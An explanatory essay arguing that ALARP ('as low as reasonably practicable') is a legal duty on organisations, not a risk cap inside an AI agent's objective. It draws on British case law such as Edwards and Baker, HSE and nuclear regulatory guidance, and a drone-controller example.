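# ALARP as a duty on organizations, not a property of an AI agent's objective

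## What is ALARP, and how can it be mistaken for a setting inside an agent?

ALARP, short for "as low as reasonably practicable", is the standard that British health and safety law applies to most of the risks people create at work. Whoever creates a risk must keep reducing it until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the safety gained. Statutes usually word this duty as "so far as is reasonably practicable", or SFAIRP. *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for new inspectors from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), treats the two phrases as interchangeable except in formal legal drafting.

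The guide defines a hazard as anything that can cause harm, such as water on a staircase or asbestos dust, and a risk as the likelihood of that harm combined with its severity. The duty holder is the person or organization legally required to reduce the risk. In Australian rail law, the term covers train operators and their contractors, manufacturers, designers and suppliers, according to *Meaning of duty to ensure safety so far as is reasonably practicable* (2021), a guideline from the national rail safety regulator, ONRSR.

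A measure is anything the duty holder could do about the risk. ONRSR gives the example of an invented freight company whose staff sometimes calculate the weight of loads by hand, which could lead to an unbalanced load derailing a train. The company considers stopping the work altogether but rejects that option. It then compares automated loading equipment with scales fitted to the old equipment, buys the more expensive automated system, and has supervisors check the hand calculations during the six to nine months before it enters service. All of these are measures, including the ones the company rejected. The risk that remains once the chosen measures are in place is the residual risk, and it is rarely zero. HSE calls it a fallacy that meeting the standard means there will be no accidents.

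ALARP favours safety when weighing cost against risk. In HSE's two extreme examples, the law does not require spending £1 million to prevent five staff from bruising their knees, but does require spending that sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people. For cases in between, the test comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal ruling, under which a duty holder who rejects a safety measure must show that its cost is out of all proportion to the reduction in risk.

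### The three regions

Alongside the duty, regulators use the Tolerability of Risk framework, which goes back to a 1992 document on nuclear power stations. It divides risks into three regions. The top region contains intolerable risks, which regulators accept only in exceptional circumstances. Risks in the middle region are tolerable only when they are ALARP, a condition that HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* states for major-accident sites. The bottom region contains broadly acceptable risks, on which regulators spend little effort. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* (Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, 2018) gives the usual boundaries as a yearly chance of death. The top region begins at 1 in 1,000 for a worker and 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, and the bottom region lies below 1 in a million. HSE is now reviewing its guidelines for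 inspectors but does not intend to change the framework's principles (HSE, 2025).

Stanley and colleagues record that industry often calls the middle band "the ALARP region". The name is misleading because the legal duty applies in all three regions, as the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) explains in *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024). The regions themselves are policy, which helps inspectors decide where to look.

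### Budgets and penalties

An AI agent is software that chooses actions, such as the controller of a delivery drone. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose, for example when to turn or slow down given the wind and the remaining battery. Engineers rarely write this rule by hand. They define a reward, which is a score for what they want, such as fast deliveries, and training adjusts the policy until it scores well. A score for deliveries alone doesn't reward the drone for avoiding a playground, so designers add a second quantity, expected harm, which is the sum of each possible outcome's harm multiplied by its probability. They can cap expected harm with a cost budget, so that training searches for the highest reward among policies whose expected harm stays below some number, d. Or they can use a penalty weight, which subtracts a fixed amount of reward for each unit of expected harm.

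Control engineers routinely use such numbers. *PRREACH* (2025) starts from an existing drone controller and looks for the nearest alternative that keeps the probability of a hazardous outcome, such as hitting someone in a crowded area, within a threshold that the operator sets. *Risk-Aware Autonomous Driving with Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (2024) combines a hard cap on a self-driving car's risk with a lower soft cap that the car may exceed for a penalty. *Safety-Aware Optimal Control of Stochastic Systems Using Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2018) calls its cap a "user-specified design parameter". The "safety budget" in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (2021) is the number of units of damage an agent can still sustain, which makes damage an allowance that the agent can use up. *Run-Time Risk Mitigation in Automated Vehicles* (2017) defines a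 safe state as one with acceptably low risk, meaning risk below a budget b.

People like this because a company can state one number in a document, test a policy against it in simulation, and let an outsider check the result. An optimizer can also use the number. *PRREACH* turns its threshold into a formula with gradients, the slopes a computer follows to search for a better controller.

Auditors of AI companies also ask for a cap on risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades the published safety policies of companies building the most advanced models, scored one company 4% for setting a risk tolerance. The company had promised to bring risk to an "appropriate" or "acceptable" level. The review found those words vague and asked for a maximum, ideally expressed in probabilities and severity. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) similarly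 contrasts the British nuclear industry's numerical boundaries with AI developers' habit of stating capability thresholds, which are proxies for risk rather than measures of it. Safety regulators do not object to caps themselves. ONRSR considers it good practice for a duty holder to set an upper limit on the risk it will accept.

### Two statements that sound alike

"The risk has been reduced ALARP" means that someone has met an obligation, while "expected harm is below d" describes a policy. To check that expected harm is below d, an engineer needs the policy and a model of the world in which it acts. An inspector checking the ALARP claim also needs to know what else the duty holder could have done and what it would have cost.

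Suppose two companies fly the same drone with the same policy over similar towns, and expected harm is below d in both. One company could route its flights along a river for a few pounds a day but has never looked into it. The other has no such route and has adopted every measure the law requires. Only the first company is in breach, but no measurement of the policy as currently flown would show this.

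A nuclear site can meet a numerical risk target without meeting the ALARP duty, and occasionally the reverse is true. ONR's lower target for the risk of death from accidents at a site is 1 in a million per person per year. Inspectors seldom press for further reductions once a site meets it, but ONR warns that this is "not a green light" for abandoning ALARP. The upper figure is 1 in 10,000. Where that figure is policy and not a legal limit, ONR may let a facility that exceeds it keep running if the duty holder shows that no reasonably practicable option would cut the risk further in the short term. This applies to some stores of hazardous material, because shutting them down does not remove the hazard. ONR then demands a longer-term plan, and still treats a missed figure as a strong sign that the duty has not been met.

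### ALARP read as a level

A clear published example of this confusion comes from automated driving. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2021) reviews 86 papers on how to find the traffic situations in which an automated vehicle might cause harm. Nobody can find them all, so the search needs a stopping point, and the review takes one from ALARP. It explains the core of "reasonably practicable" as controlling the risk of harm "to an expected level". Engineers must then work out how to control the risk and how to determine the level. The explanation doesn't mention the cost of a further safety measure or anyone who has to weigh that cost. An engineer who read ALARP this way could write the expected level as d, give it to a training run and consider the principle satisfied.

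*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) conflates the ALARP duty with the tolerability regions. Commenting on a British defence standard, it takes ALARP to mean that risks must be reduced until they are tolerable or acceptable. It acknowledges that ALARP can demand more than the absence of unreasonable risk, but objects that a new technology may have no practicable way of reaching an acceptable level, and that ALARP may therefore leave a safety gap. This objection is much weaker once the two ideas are separated. The Ministry of Defence's own scheme requires someone in its structure of duty holders to declare a risk "Tolerable and ALARP" (MOD, 2019). These are separate findings, because a risk that nobody can practicably reduce any further may still be too high to tolerate.

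A more careful study, with HSE staff among its co-authors, gives a correct definition of ALARP but still treats it as a level of risk. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025) defines ALARP as reducing risk until further reduction becomes disproportionate, and adds that this establishes "a threshold for acceptable risk". Its example is an image classifier that looks for defects in X-rays of welds. The study tested the classifier on 246 images, then compared the expected cost of relying on a human inspector, the classifier, or a mixture of the two. It calculated that further testing on 100 images showing one serious type of defect would be worth at most £5,107. According to the paper, model risk "has reached ALARP" at the point where more testing costs more than it gains.

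That point is the break-even of ordinary cost-benefit analysis. According to HSE's guide, the law may require a measure even when its costs exceed its benefits, so a duty holder who stopped at break-even could stop too early. The calculation also covers only one kind of measure, more testing. But Di Francesco and colleagues also expect duty holders to document the decision, assign responsibilities and compile evidence that further risk reduction would be disproportionate, which is much closer to the duty than their threshold is.

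Treating ALARP as a property of a system goes wrong in another way when the system has parts. Menon, Bloomfield and Clement (2013), in *Interpreting ALARP*, examined real safety arguments from several industries and kept finding the same pattern: the risk of the whole system is ALARP because the risk from each hazard is ALARP. This assumes that ALARP adds up over hazards, and they list six circumstances in which it does not:

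- The list of hazards is incomplete.
- Hazards depend on one another, so the analysis counts some sources of risk twice.
- Systems depend on one another, or share a cause of failure, in ways the analysis misses.
- A measure against one risk raises another. On a submarine, a precaution against fire may make drowning more likely.
- A measure is too expensive for any single hazard or system but worth its price across several, as with software-checking tools.
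- Several hazards draw on one limited resource, such as an operator's attention, and arrive together.

A budget can be divided, as when *PRREACH* splits its overall threshold into smaller ones for each time step, chosen so that together they respect the total. The formula that Menon and colleagues sketch for ALARP instead applies to a complete set of choices about how to design, build and operate a system. A set is ALARP if no rival set offers lower risk either for less money or for extra money at an agreed rate of exchange between money and risk. They present the formula as an aid to thought that needs further study, and even under it, whether a set of choices is ALARP depends on the alternatives.

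Recent writing on AI uses the phrase both ways. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) calls for developers and auditors to gain confidence that an AI system "has adequately addressed its safety risks" so far as is reasonably practicable. Grammatically, at least, this makes the system the party that performs the duty. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) discusses safety cases for advanced AI, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. It assigns the judgment to a person, the "risk owner", who may judge further limits grossly disproportionate and deploy the system.

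*Clear, Compelling Arguments* also raises a difficulty for any cap on expected harm. If human extinction counts as infinitely bad, even the smallest chance of it makes expected harm infinite, and no policy can stay under the cap d, however high d is set. The paper offers ALARP as a way to ease the problem. ALARP can do this only if risks are weighed by judgment rather than by multiplying probability by harm, since an infinite harm would also outweigh any cost in a cost-benefit calculation.

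Regulators themselves use the word "level". HSE writes in its guide that ALARP "describes the level to which we expect to see workplace risks controlled", and ONR writes throughout of reducing "the level of risk". Engineers Australia, a professional body, goes further and presents two approaches, with SFAIRP concerned with precautions and ALARP with risk levels, though HSE and ONRSR hold that both terms call for essentially the same test. But HSE also writes in its guide that "there is no simple formula for computing what is ALARP". ONR has no algorithm for deciding when a disproportion is gross, and ONRSR rules out any simple formula into which a duty holder feeds known values.

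HSE's two remarks are consistent if the ALARP level is the result of the duty holder's decisions. A duty holder looks for measures and adopts those whose cost is not grossly disproportionate, and the risk that remains is the ALARP level for that activity in that place. With a cost budget, an engineer picks the level d first and then trains a policy to stay within it. A duty holder could do the weighing beforehand and enter the resulting level as d, so that the number recorded a real judgment, but the training run would look the same if someone had copied the number from another project.

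## Who owes the duty, and what must they show?

In 1949 the Court of Appeal held the National Coal Board, which owned the mine where Joseph Edwards worked, liable for his death because its officials had never made the judgment that ALARP requires. Edwards was a timberman, who propped up the mine's roof and sides. He was walking along an underground road when part of its side fell and killed him. A fossilised tree had left a slippery seam hidden in the rock. His widow sued the Board, as *Reasonably practicable*, a chapter in a legal sourcebook, records.

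The Coal Mines Act 1911 required owners to make the roof and sides of every such road secure. An owner who failed could escape liability only by proving that it had not been reasonably practicable to avoid or prevent the failure. The Board argued that the walls had looked very strong, and that if this road needed supports, so did every road in every mine, which would cost too much. The court rejected the comparison because the Board had to support only the roads that needed it. More than half of them already had artificial supports. According to CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a summary by a legal advice organisation, the Board lost because its officials "had never applied their minds" to whether supporting this road was reasonably practicable.

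Lord Justice Asquith said the officials should have made the "computation" required of an owner before any accident happens, weighing the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it. An owner need not make a sacrifice that is grossly disproportionate to the risk, but the owner must prove the disproportion. The court therefore did not need to work out what the supports would have cost. The drone company that never looked into a river route would have the same difficulty as the Board in proving that the sacrifice was grossly disproportionate.

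### The presumption in favour of a measure

HSE draws a presumption from this case: its inspectors start from the position that the duty holder will adopt a measure.

Suppose a safety measure costs £200,000 and analysts value the harm it would prevent at £100,000. A company using ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject it. Under ALARP, the company must adopt it unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. HSE expects duty holders to accept a greater disproportion when the initial risk is greater, so with these same figures the company might have to adopt the measure at a high-risk site but not at a low-risk one.

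The presumption also matters when nobody has good figures. An analyst who balances costs against benefits needs an estimate of both to reach a conclusion, but a duty holder who has no estimate of the cost has no grounds for refusing the measure and must either adopt it or find out what it would cost.

HSE also tells its inspectors that they cannot insist on every control that someone could imagine, or require barrier after barrier regardless of cost. If a few companies adopt an unusually high standard, it does not become the legal standard for everyone else. A company that has set itself a stricter standard than the law requires may later relax it, provided the new arrangements still meet the duty.

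### Good practice and first principles

Most duty holders never have to do the weighing from scratch. Inspectors usually compare a company's controls with good practice, meaning the controls that HSE has recognised as satisfying the law when properly applied to a relevant case. HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003) lists several sources of good practice, including approved codes of practice, official guidance, technical standards and guidance agreed by a trade federation. An unwritten custom can also qualify if an industry has defined and established it well enough.

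If a prosecutor proves that a duty holder did not follow a relevant part of an approved code, the court will find the duty holder at fault unless the duty holder can show that it complied with the law in some other way. A duty holder who follows the code has done enough to comply with the law on the specific matters the code covers.

Following good practice saves a duty holder work because somebody has already compared the risk with the sacrifice. HSE must be satisfied that a practice takes account of costs, benefits and technical feasibility before recognising it. The practice should also use hazard removal and physical engineering controls as much as possible, and rely as little as possible on procedures and protective equipment. A duty holder may choose a different approach, but HSE will then seek assurance that the risks are no greater than they would be under good practice.

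In 2026 ONR published a policy on how its inspectors use good practice in the nuclear industry. *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reports that the policy describes good practice as a regulatory concept that the law does not prescribe. Inspectors may draw on codes, guidance and international sources, but they still judge whether the duty holder has met a legal duty that sets a goal.

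Sometimes good practice is not enough. The technology may be new, the situation may be complex, or an accident could harm many people in circumstances that existing standards only partly cover. HSE then expects the duty holder to work through these steps:

1. Review the possible accidents and the arrangements for preventing, controlling and limiting them.
2. Identify the relevant good practice and follow it as far as it applies.
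3. Ask whether any other measures would reduce the risk further.
4. Decide which of those measures are reasonably practicable, and adopt them.

HSE calls the last comparison a decision on "first principles", and it often needs no arithmetic. The duty holder must adopt a measure that is cheap and would greatly reduce the risk, but probably need not adopt one that is very expensive and would barely reduce it. Harder cases may need a formal cost-benefit analysis, which converts both the risk reduction and the sacrifice into money. HSE treats the result as one consideration among several, because the analysis rests on many assumptions and public concern about a risk may also matter.

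When an accident could have severe consequences, HSE gives more weight to sound engineering and operating practice than to arguments about the probability of failure. This limits how far a duty holder can rely on a low figure for expected harm. The figure may be low only because the company estimated a tiny probability for a terrible outcome, and HSE is reluctant to rely on that estimate.

An official numerical limit can still be important evidence in court. In the UK Supreme Court's *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group* (2011), a case about hearing loss among knitting workers, Lord Dyson considered a code of practice that set a noise limit. He wrote that when a responsible or official body has called a level of risk acceptable, this is likely to be "cogent evidence" that an employer can reasonably disregard the risk. A cost budget that a company chose for itself does not have this status. To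 use it as evidence of compliance, the company would have to explain how it arrived at the number and what else it could have done.

### What the prosecution and the accused must prove

The main British duties are now in the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*. Section 2 requires every employer to ensure the health, safety and welfare of its employees at work, so far as is reasonably practicable. Section 3 requires employers to run their business without exposing other people to health or safety risks, so far as is reasonably practicable. For the drone company, section 2 covers the ground crew who load the aircraft, and section 3 covers the people living under the flight path.

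Both sections prescribe a result and leave the employer to choose how to achieve it. In *R v Chargot* (2008), the House of Lords, then the highest court, considered how this affects what a prosecutor has to prove. The prosecution must show that the employer did not achieve the required result, for example because it exposed people to a risk, but need not identify and prove specific breaches. According to LCCSA's *R v Chargot Ltd* (2008), a summary for criminal lawyers, the prosecution must do more than assert that a risk existed, and the overriding test is whether the defendant has had fair notice of the case against it.

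Lord Hope, who gave the leading speech in *Chargot*, also limited the duty to material risks, meaning those that a sensible person would notice and take precautions against. He excluded trivial or fanciful risks and said, in a passage that the UK Supreme Court later quoted, that the Act does not demand a workplace free of all risk.

Once the prosecution has done its part, section 40 requires the accused employer to prove that it was "not reasonably practicable to do more than was in fact done". The House of Lords had already placed this burden on employers in *Nimmo v Alexander Cowan* (1968), a case under older factory legislation, though only by a majority. When an MP asked for the burden to move to the prosecution, the minister Harold Walker refused. He said that the section was there to put the matter beyond doubt, and that defendants would already have considered what was practicable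 as part of their duty (Hansard, 18 February 1975).

Making the accused prove anything in a criminal trial is controversial, because courts normally presume innocence. The law firm CMS explains in *Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 and the reverse burden* that trial courts reached conflicting decisions on section 40 until the Court of Appeal upheld the reverse burden in *Davies v Health and Safety Executive* (2002). The burden may decide few cases. Lord Dyson accepted in *Baker*, which concerned a similar burden under the Factories Act 1961, that courts would rarely decide such a case on the burden of proof alone. But the reverse burden still determines what a careful company needs to keep on file.

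Under section 40, the drone company would need more than a log showing that expected harm stayed below d. It would need evidence about the measures it considered and rejected, such as the river route, a heavier parachute or fewer flights during school hours.

Breaching these duties is a crime. According to Elliott and Appleby's *Reasonably practicable*, the maximum penalty under the 1974 Act was originally an unlimited fine. The Health and Safety (Offences) Act 2008 later made imprisonment available for more offences. People who suffer harm cannot sue under the Act's general duties, but older civil cases such as *Edwards* still guide the courts on what "reasonably practicable" means.

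### Assigning a task and transferring the duty

Companies rarely do all their own safety work. In *Wilsons and Clyde Coal v English* (1937), a coal company argued that it had passed on its duty by hiring an expert. Mr English was repairing an airway in a mine when the haulage plant started moving. He could not reach a safe manhole in time, and the machinery crushed him. isurv's *Wilsons and Clyde Coal Co Ltd v English* indicates that he survived and claimed damages.

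The company blamed English for not taking another route or warning the person in charge of the machinery. It also argued that it had handed responsibility for a safe system of work to an experienced employee, according to Forbes Solicitors' *Back To Basics* (2026). The House of Lords unanimously rejected this defence. An employer may delegate the creation of a safe system but remains answerable for its safety.

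Lawyers call this a non-delegable duty. Teaching material from Oxford University Press distinguishes it from vicarious liability, under which an employer is liable for a wrong that its employee commits at work. An employer that breaches a non-delegable duty is liable for its own failure.

*English* concerned a common law duty, but statutory duties can work in the same way. In *Baker*, Lord Mance held that the duty in the Factories Act to keep workplaces safe was non-delegable. The employer was responsible for meeting it whether it acted directly, through its own staff or through independent contractors. It had to make the workplace safe or take all reasonably practicable measures towards that, so it was not liable for every accident. But it could not excuse a missing measure by saying that somebody else was supposed to provide it.

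Section 14 of Australia's Work Health and Safety Act 2011 provides that a duty "cannot be transferred to another person". Under section 16, several people can owe the same duty, and each must fulfil it as far as they can influence and control the matter. Hiring a contractor can therefore add a duty holder without relieving the existing ones of their duties.

The drone company might pay a consultancy to survey its routes, a software firm to train the policy, and a manager to approve the flights. The company can assign these tasks freely, but if the consultancy overlooks the river route, the company must still prove that it could not reasonably have done more. It could support its case with evidence that it chose a competent consultancy, gave it the right information and checked its findings. The contract alone would not help, because it shows only who was supposed to do the work.

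A duty holder can also remain formally responsible for decisions it no longer understands. The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) finds this problem in the nuclear industry's safety cases. It calls for short, practical documents that duty holders own and understand, instead of ones that consultancies write to "tick boxes for regulators". An operator that has others write its safety case still owes the duty, but if it cannot explain the case, it is badly placed to show that it has met that duty.

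### The dispute over gross disproportion

How far a measure's cost must exceed its benefit before a duty holder can refuse it is a legal choice, and countries have made it in different ways. Section 18 of the Australian Act lists what a duty holder must weigh: the likelihood of the harm, its severity, what the duty holder knows or ought to know, and which ways of reducing the risk are available and suitable. Cost comes last, including whether it is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The British Act of 1974 neither defines "reasonably practicable" nor mentions gross disproportion. That test comes from the court decision in *Edwards*, so judges can reconsider it.

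The House of Lords took a looser view as early as 1954, in *Marshall v Gotham*. A mine roof had fallen and killed a man because of a rare geological condition that nobody knew how to detect beforehand. Lord Reid wrote that an employer must take a practicable precaution "unless in the whole circumstances that would be unreasonable". He considered how rare the danger was and the considerable, though not prohibitive, expense of propping the roof. He added that props would have given incomplete protection and a false sense of security. Lord Keith doubted that anyone could settle such a case solely by comparing the risk with the sacrifice.

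The sharpest criticism came in *Baker*. The Court of Appeal had held that an employer could refuse a precaution only if there was "at least a substantial disproportion" between the burden and the risk. In paragraph 84 of the Supreme Court's judgment, Lord Mance called this an "unjustified gloss" on a statute that required the employer to do all that was reasonably practicable. He was criticising the milder word "substantial", although people sometimes quote the remark as a rejection of gross disproportion. His objection applies at least as strongly to "gross", which adds more to the statute.

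Paragraph 84 is weak legal authority, though. Lord Mance had already decided the case on another ground and acknowledged that he did not strictly need to rule on the Court of Appeal's approach to reasonable practicability. Lord Dyson adopted the two paragraphs before it but did not mention it. Lord Saville agreed in general terms with both Lord Mance and Lord Dyson. Of the two dissenting judges, Lord Kerr held that the employer must establish a gross disproportion, and Lord Clarke relied on that part of Lord Kerr's judgment. HSE still uses the *Edwards* test in its guidance, and a duty holder who relied on paragraph 84 to reject a measure would be taking a considerable legal risk.

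### The nuclear reforms

In January 2025 the Prime Minister commissioned the independent Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, led by the economist John Fingleton, to review nuclear regulation. Its *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* blamed much of the industry's caution on how duty holders and regulators interpret "reasonably practicable". It found that they concentrate on reducing risk locally and often neglect cost, delay and national priorities.

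Its eighth recommendation would replace gross disproportion with a plain test of proportionality. The law firm Burges Salmon, which had proposed substantively the same test to the taskforce, quotes the new test as "what is proportionate" in the light of several considerations, including the level of risk. In the earlier example, a company could then argue that spending £200,000 to prevent £100,000 of harm was disproportionate, without having to show gross disproportion.

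In March 2026 the UK government said that it accepted the principle of all 47 recommendations, but it made a narrower promise on this one. It undertook to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation for the nuclear industry, which could keep the existing test and only clarify it. It would consult by summer 2026 and intended to finalise any changes by the end of the year. It also promised that any option it chose would maintain the protection of workers and the public. That will be hard to reconcile with a plain proportionality test, which would let operators refuse some measures that they now have to adopt. Under such a test, the government could keep its promise only if those measures do little for safety.

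The government believes some of them are. It points out that ONR's guidance gives a target of 0.02 millisieverts a year for the public's radiation dose from a nuclear site, while the average person in the UK receives 2.6 millisieverts a year from all sources. In its view, this target leads regulators to impose expensive upgrades that bring no health benefit. It asked a separate expert panel to define terms such as "tolerable" and "broadly acceptable" for the nuclear industry by June 2026, without changing the legal dose limits or the Tolerability of Risk framework itself.

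At the end of September, Wangmo reported that the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, had found significant progress on only 10 of the 47 recommendations. Clarifications of how to define risk were more than 90 days late. Regulators had meanwhile begun changing what they could without new legislation, and ONR and the Environment Agency reported their plans to ministers that month, according to World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026). ONR also consulted on its Safety Assessment Principles, which guide inspectors when they judge safety cases but cannot change the statutory test. It expected to publish the final version in December 2026, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026).

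According to *UK Races to Rewrite Nuclear Rules by 2027* (Bradstock, 2026), the government still aimed in late November to complete the whole overhaul by the end of 2027, although delays remained a concern. It is unclear from public reporting up to early December whether the consultation on gross disproportion has opened, whether the expert panel has reported, or when a bill will reach Parliament. Until legislation changes the test, *Edwards* applies to nuclear operators as it does to everyone else.

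A July 2026 proposal in the United States would drop a related rule, ALARA ("as low as reasonably achievable"), which requires operators to keep radiation doses as far below the legal limits as they reasonably can. Without it, operators who met the limits would have no general obligation to reduce doses further.

If Parliament adopts a new test for nuclear sites alone, a nuclear operator and a drone company could face the same risk and the same cost of reducing it, but only the drone company would have to pay. An engineer who based a penalty weight on today's weighting would be hard-coding a figure that courts and legislatures have left open and can revise. The trained policy would keep applying the old weighting after the law changed, until someone retrained it.

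## At what moment is the duty judged, and on what knowledge?

Courts judge a duty holder on what it knew, or ought to have known, when it acted or failed to act. In *Marshall v Gotham*, which concerned a mine roof with an undetectable fault, Lord Oaksey agreed that the relevant assessment was the best one available immediately before the accident. The fullest modern treatment is the UK Supreme Court's *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited and others* (2011), where the judges had to decide what knitting companies should have done in the 1970s and 1980s about noise that the authorities tolerated then but later restricted.

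### Noise in the knitting factories

Mrs Baker started work at a factory in Sutton in Ashfield, Nottinghamshire, in 1971, when she was 15. For the next 18 years the noise around her averaged about 85 decibels over an eight-hour day. The noise slightly damaged her hearing and contributed slightly to her tinnitus. The trial judge, Judge Inglis, valued this harm at £5,000. Seven employees brought test cases against four companies, and only she proved that noise at work had damaged her hearing.

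The companies relied on a code of practice that the Department of Employment had published in 1972. It recommended that steady noise should not exceed 90 decibels over an eight-hour day. The code warned that some people are much more susceptible than others, and that keeping to the limit was not guaranteed to remove all risk of hearing loss. From 1976 a British Standard gave employers a way to estimate how many workers a particular noise level would harm, but it referred them back to the code for a limit. Factory inspectors also used 90 decibels as their limit. In 1975 an inspector measured 89 decibels at Pretty Polly, one of the four companies, and recommended no action.

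Official opinion shifted during the 1980s. The European Commission proposed a limit of 85 decibels in 1982 but withdrew it two years later. A milder directive in 1986 required employers to make ear protectors available above 85 decibels and ensure their use above 90. A British consultation document made these terms widely known in 1987 and 1988, and the new regulations took effect on 1 January 1990.

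Judge Inglis held in 2007 that average employers could rely on the code until the new terms became generally known. He then allowed them two years to introduce protection, so they were potentially liable only from January 1990. The Court of Appeal disagreed in 2009, reasoning that what is objectively safe cannot change with time, so a factory that deafened people had been unsafe all along, whatever anyone believed. It found that employers could have worked out the risk by early 1977, and made them liable under the Factories Act 1961 from January 1978.

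The Supreme Court restored Judge Inglis's decision by three votes to two. Lord Mance wrote that safety depends on "the knowledge and standards of the time". Otherwise, he argued, courts would judge the past by the view of safety current on the day of the hearing. Lord Saville thought the opposing view relied too heavily on hindsight.

The majority based its ruling on the word "safe", but Lord Mance and Lord Dyson wrote that "reasonably practicable" also allows courts to consider the knowledge and standards of the period. The two dissenting judges accepted the point about knowledge. Lord Kerr explained that an employer cannot reasonably be expected to adopt a measure without knowing that anyone needs it.

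Woods (2011), in *Case Comment*, concluded that the ruling effectively eliminated claims over noise of 85 to 90 decibels between 1978 and 1990. This slightly overstates the ruling's effect, because two of the companies were still potentially liable from the start of 1985.

### The dissent

Lord Kerr and Lord Clarke thought employers should have known about the danger, and acted on it, much earlier. An employer who relied on the code for its limit must also have read its warning that some workers remained at risk below that limit. From 1976 the employer could have calculated how many. Judge Inglis did so himself at the trial, using data that had existed since the 1970s. He also found that neither cost nor difficulty justified employers' failure to offer ear protection below 90 decibels.

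Lord Kerr was especially critical of the expert evidence. One engineer said he had advised employers on how to comply with the code, which is a different question from how to avoid foreseeable harm to their workers. Lord Clarke added that the science had scarcely changed since 1970, but industry and regulators had changed their view of how much risk they could disregard.

Lord Mance replied that the tables showed no obvious noise level below which employers need not act. They predicted poor hearing in an extra 6% of 60-year-olds who had worked for 40 years at 86 decibels, 5% at 85 and 4% at 84. If employers had to act on every risk they could calculate, they would have had to act at levels that almost nobody then considered a problem. According to the trial evidence, nobody in industry used the tables this way.

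The dissent seems stronger on the measure in dispute. Ear protectors were cheap, and uncertainty about where to stop is a poor reason for not offering them at 86 decibels. But the majority's ruling is the law, and under it an average employer could know for more than a decade that some workers were at risk and still meet its duty by following the code.

### Public and private knowledge

Both sides in *Baker* accepted a description of the employer's duty from *Stokes v Guest, Keen and Nettlefold* (1968), a negligence case. An employer must consider safety in light of what it "knows or ought to know". Where knowledge is developing, the employer must keep reasonably up to date and not be too slow to apply what it learns.

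Ignorance of a risk is therefore no defence if a reasonable employer would have known about it. Guy Warwick, the smallest of the four companies, produced no evidence that anyone there had heard of the 1972 code, but it still became potentially liable on the same date as other average employers. However, employers aren't required to know everything in print. In an earlier case about deafness among shipyard workers, Mr Justice Mustill observed that no employer can read every textbook or attend every conference, and that courts should be slow to blame one for failing to do more than the rest of its industry.

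Following a code does not always protect an employer. Lord Dyson gave three examples of codes that might not: one weakened by heavy lobbying from interested parties, one from a field where everyone had come to accept the danger as inevitable, and one that had fallen behind the latest science and technology.

An employer that knows more than average about a risk may have to do more, and sooner. This is why Pretty Polly and Meridian, a subsidiary of the textile group Courtaulds, had to act by the start of 1985. In December 1982 Pretty Polly's work studies department circulated a table showing that 10% of workers would suffer hearing damage after 40 years at 85 decibels. In early 1983 Courtaulds' lawyers and medical officer strongly recommended ear protectors for anyone working in noise of 85 to 90 decibels. Courtaulds had also opposed the European proposal because of its cost, without claiming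 that such noise was harmless. Judge Inglis concluded that both companies understood the danger by the beginning of 1983, and gave them two years to act.

He admitted that this result was unattractive, since it left companies with safety departments worse off than companies that "wallow in relative ignorance". Lord Mance would have treated all four companies alike. He agreed that extra diligence can bring the duty forward when it uncovers new facts, but in his view these two companies had merely taken a stricter view of facts that were available to everyone. Lord Dyson answered that they had realised the limit was no longer acceptable, and that this was enough to make them liable. Lord Mance's view did not win a majority, so the 1985 date stood.

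The boundary between average and greater knowledge is hard to draw. A risk manager at Quantum, the group responsible for Mrs Baker's factory, also knew about the 1982 proposal. In 1983 an insurer suggested protection there above 87 decibels. The Supreme Court still accepted Judge Inglis's finding that Quantum's managers understood no more than most employers did.

### A duty that continues

A company's duty changes as knowledge changes, even after it has chosen its controls. HSE expects duty holders to review the available controls from time to time and consider whether they need new ones. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, guidance on major hazards that HSE has since withdrawn, called this a "continuing duty" and applied it to the risks as well as the controls.

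A control that was once too expensive may become reasonably practicable when its price falls. Sound evidence that a hazard is much worse than people thought also calls for stronger controls. If the evidence shows the hazard is much less serious, HSE will accept weaker controls, provided the risk is still ALARP. According to the withdrawn guidance, such relaxations would be exceptional, for instance when a substance proved far less toxic than scientists had believed.

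Duty holders do not have to install every new improvement, particularly on old equipment. A measure that the law requires at a new plant may not be reasonably practicable at an existing one, although a partial upgrade or a different measure might be. For example, the drone company might have to fit a new type of parachute to the aircraft it buys next year, but not to aircraft it will retire in six months. It would still have to consider cheaper precautions for the old aircraft, such as keeping them away from crowds.

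### Accidents, clean records and later evidence

Courts judge the duty on the position before an accident, so the accident itself does not prove a breach. Lord Mance wrote in *Baker* that an injury to one person is not enough to show that a workplace was unsafe. HSE likewise holds that accidents can still happen when a risk is ALARP.

A lack of proven injuries does not show compliance either. The UK Supreme Court held that Meridian and Pretty Polly had been in breach of duty from 1985, although none of the claimants who had worked for them proved hearing loss from noise there.

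When accidents are rare, a clean record may not show that the risk is low. Suppose each drone flight has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing someone. The probability of 10,000 flights without a death is (1 − 0.00001)^10,000, or about 90%. If the risk were ten times higher, the company would still have a 37% chance of a clean record.

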